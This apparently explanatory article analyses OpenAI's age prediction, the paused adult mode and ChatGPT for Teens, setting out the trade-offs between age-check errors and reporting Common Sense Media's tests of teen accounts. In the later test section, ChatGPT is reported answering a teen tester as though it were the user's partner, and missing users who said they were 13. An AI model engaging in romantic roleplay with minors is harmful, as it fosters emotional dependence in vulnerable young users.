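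In its January 2026 announcement of age prediction, OpenAI put protecting teenagers first, then added that the system "also enables us to treat adults like adults". Putting the adult mode on hold removed the most prominent use for adults, but the reasons for protecting teenagers remained. Families had sued over deaths and other harm they blamed on ChatGPT, and the US Federal Trade Commission was looking into chatbots' effects on young people, so OpenAI would have needed some way to identify minors even without a plan to allow erotica.

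Since August 18, 2026, age checks have mainly determined whether a person is placed in ChatGPT for Teens. A stated, verified or predicted age can put someone there, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that the rollout was global, with Australia due to have it in full on September 8. Common Sense Media describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for an account.

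The hold on Naughty chats removed a possible use of Persona but left its existing one in place. Adults might have sent it a selfie to unlock the new setting. They still send one to correct a wrong age prediction, either to get back the ordinary version of ChatGPT or to avoid losing it.

That changes what each kind of mistake costs.

| Mistake | Check used to unlock Naughty chats | Check used to place people in ChatGPT for Teens |
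|---|---|---|
| Minor taken for an adult | The minor can turn on sexual language | The minor misses protections on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders |
| Adult taken for a minor | The adult loses an optional extra | The adult loses part of the ordinary service |

For Naughty chats, letting in a minor was clearly a worse mistake than keeping out an adult. An adult wrongly kept out would have lost one feature, and only adults who wanted it would have noticed. OpenAI could therefore have set a strict cut-off without inconveniencing most users.

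With ChatGPT for Teens, mistaking a minor for an adult and mistaking an adult for a minor are both more serious. A 14-year-old taken for an adult goes without protections that might matter in a crisis, which is worse than reading a sex scene. But a strict cut-off now also restricts adults who never asked for anything sexual, and they may have to show their face to a company they have never heard of to lift the restrictions. Missing a minor is still probably the worse error in any single case, but the number of adults affected is now a much stronger reason not to set the cut-off too strictly.

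The effect of a delay also depends on where a person starts. If OpenAI had kept Naughty chats locked until a person proved their age, a slow or undecided system would have kept minors out. But an account registered to an adult starts in the adult version, so a minor using it stays there until the system detects them. The same software could therefore be safe enough to control access to Naughty chats but not to move minors out of the adult version.

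The change of purpose also does nothing to reduce adults' dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules for teenagers now cover more than sexual roleplay. ChatGPT also shouldn't use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls this an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That goes too far, since some adults enjoy a warm or romantic chatbot without harm, and a rule suited to a 13-year-old may be needlessly strict for a 40-year-old. But he is right that these limits depend on an age check, and that vulnerable adults who pass it don't get them.

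### What the October tests add

In one part of its October 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media tested accounts registered to 19-year-olds, which stayed in the adult version through a week of prompts about middle school and puberty. The testers started more than 160 new chats and wrote both during and after school hours, so it is less likely that the system failed only because they were active at the same times as an office worker. ChatGPT didn't ask any of them for a selfie or document, even after they had written that they were 13. The test covered only several accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it can't give an error rate.

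The limits on sexual content mostly worked on accounts known to belong to teenagers. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in Common Sense Media's main set of prompts both before and after the August launch, so the new version doesn't explain those refusals.

The testers did find a milder failure, in which ChatGPT turned away a direct line such as "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as though it were the user's partner. These examples aren't sexually explicit, but they conflict with OpenAI's rule against romantic roleplay with minors, and they concern attachment more than erotica. The testers didn't try Voice mode or image generation, so the results don't cover sexual content there.

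The tests suggest that ChatGPT protects teenagers from sexual content fairly well once it has identified them as teenagers, but that it is less reliable at identifying them. If Naughty chats had been available to every account OpenAI treated as adult, the testers' 19-year-old accounts would have qualified. A separate filter might still have blocked a user who claimed to be 13, but Common Sense Media saw no extra safeguards when ChatGPT acknowledged that age.

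Fowler, who works with the institute that ran the tests, wants OpenAI to detect teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before anyone gets access. The assessment recommends treating every user as underage until they verify that they are an adult. That would close the gap the testers found, except for minors who fool Persona or borrow an adult's account. It would also require hundreds of millions of adults to provide a selfie or an ID to keep using ChatGPT as they do now.
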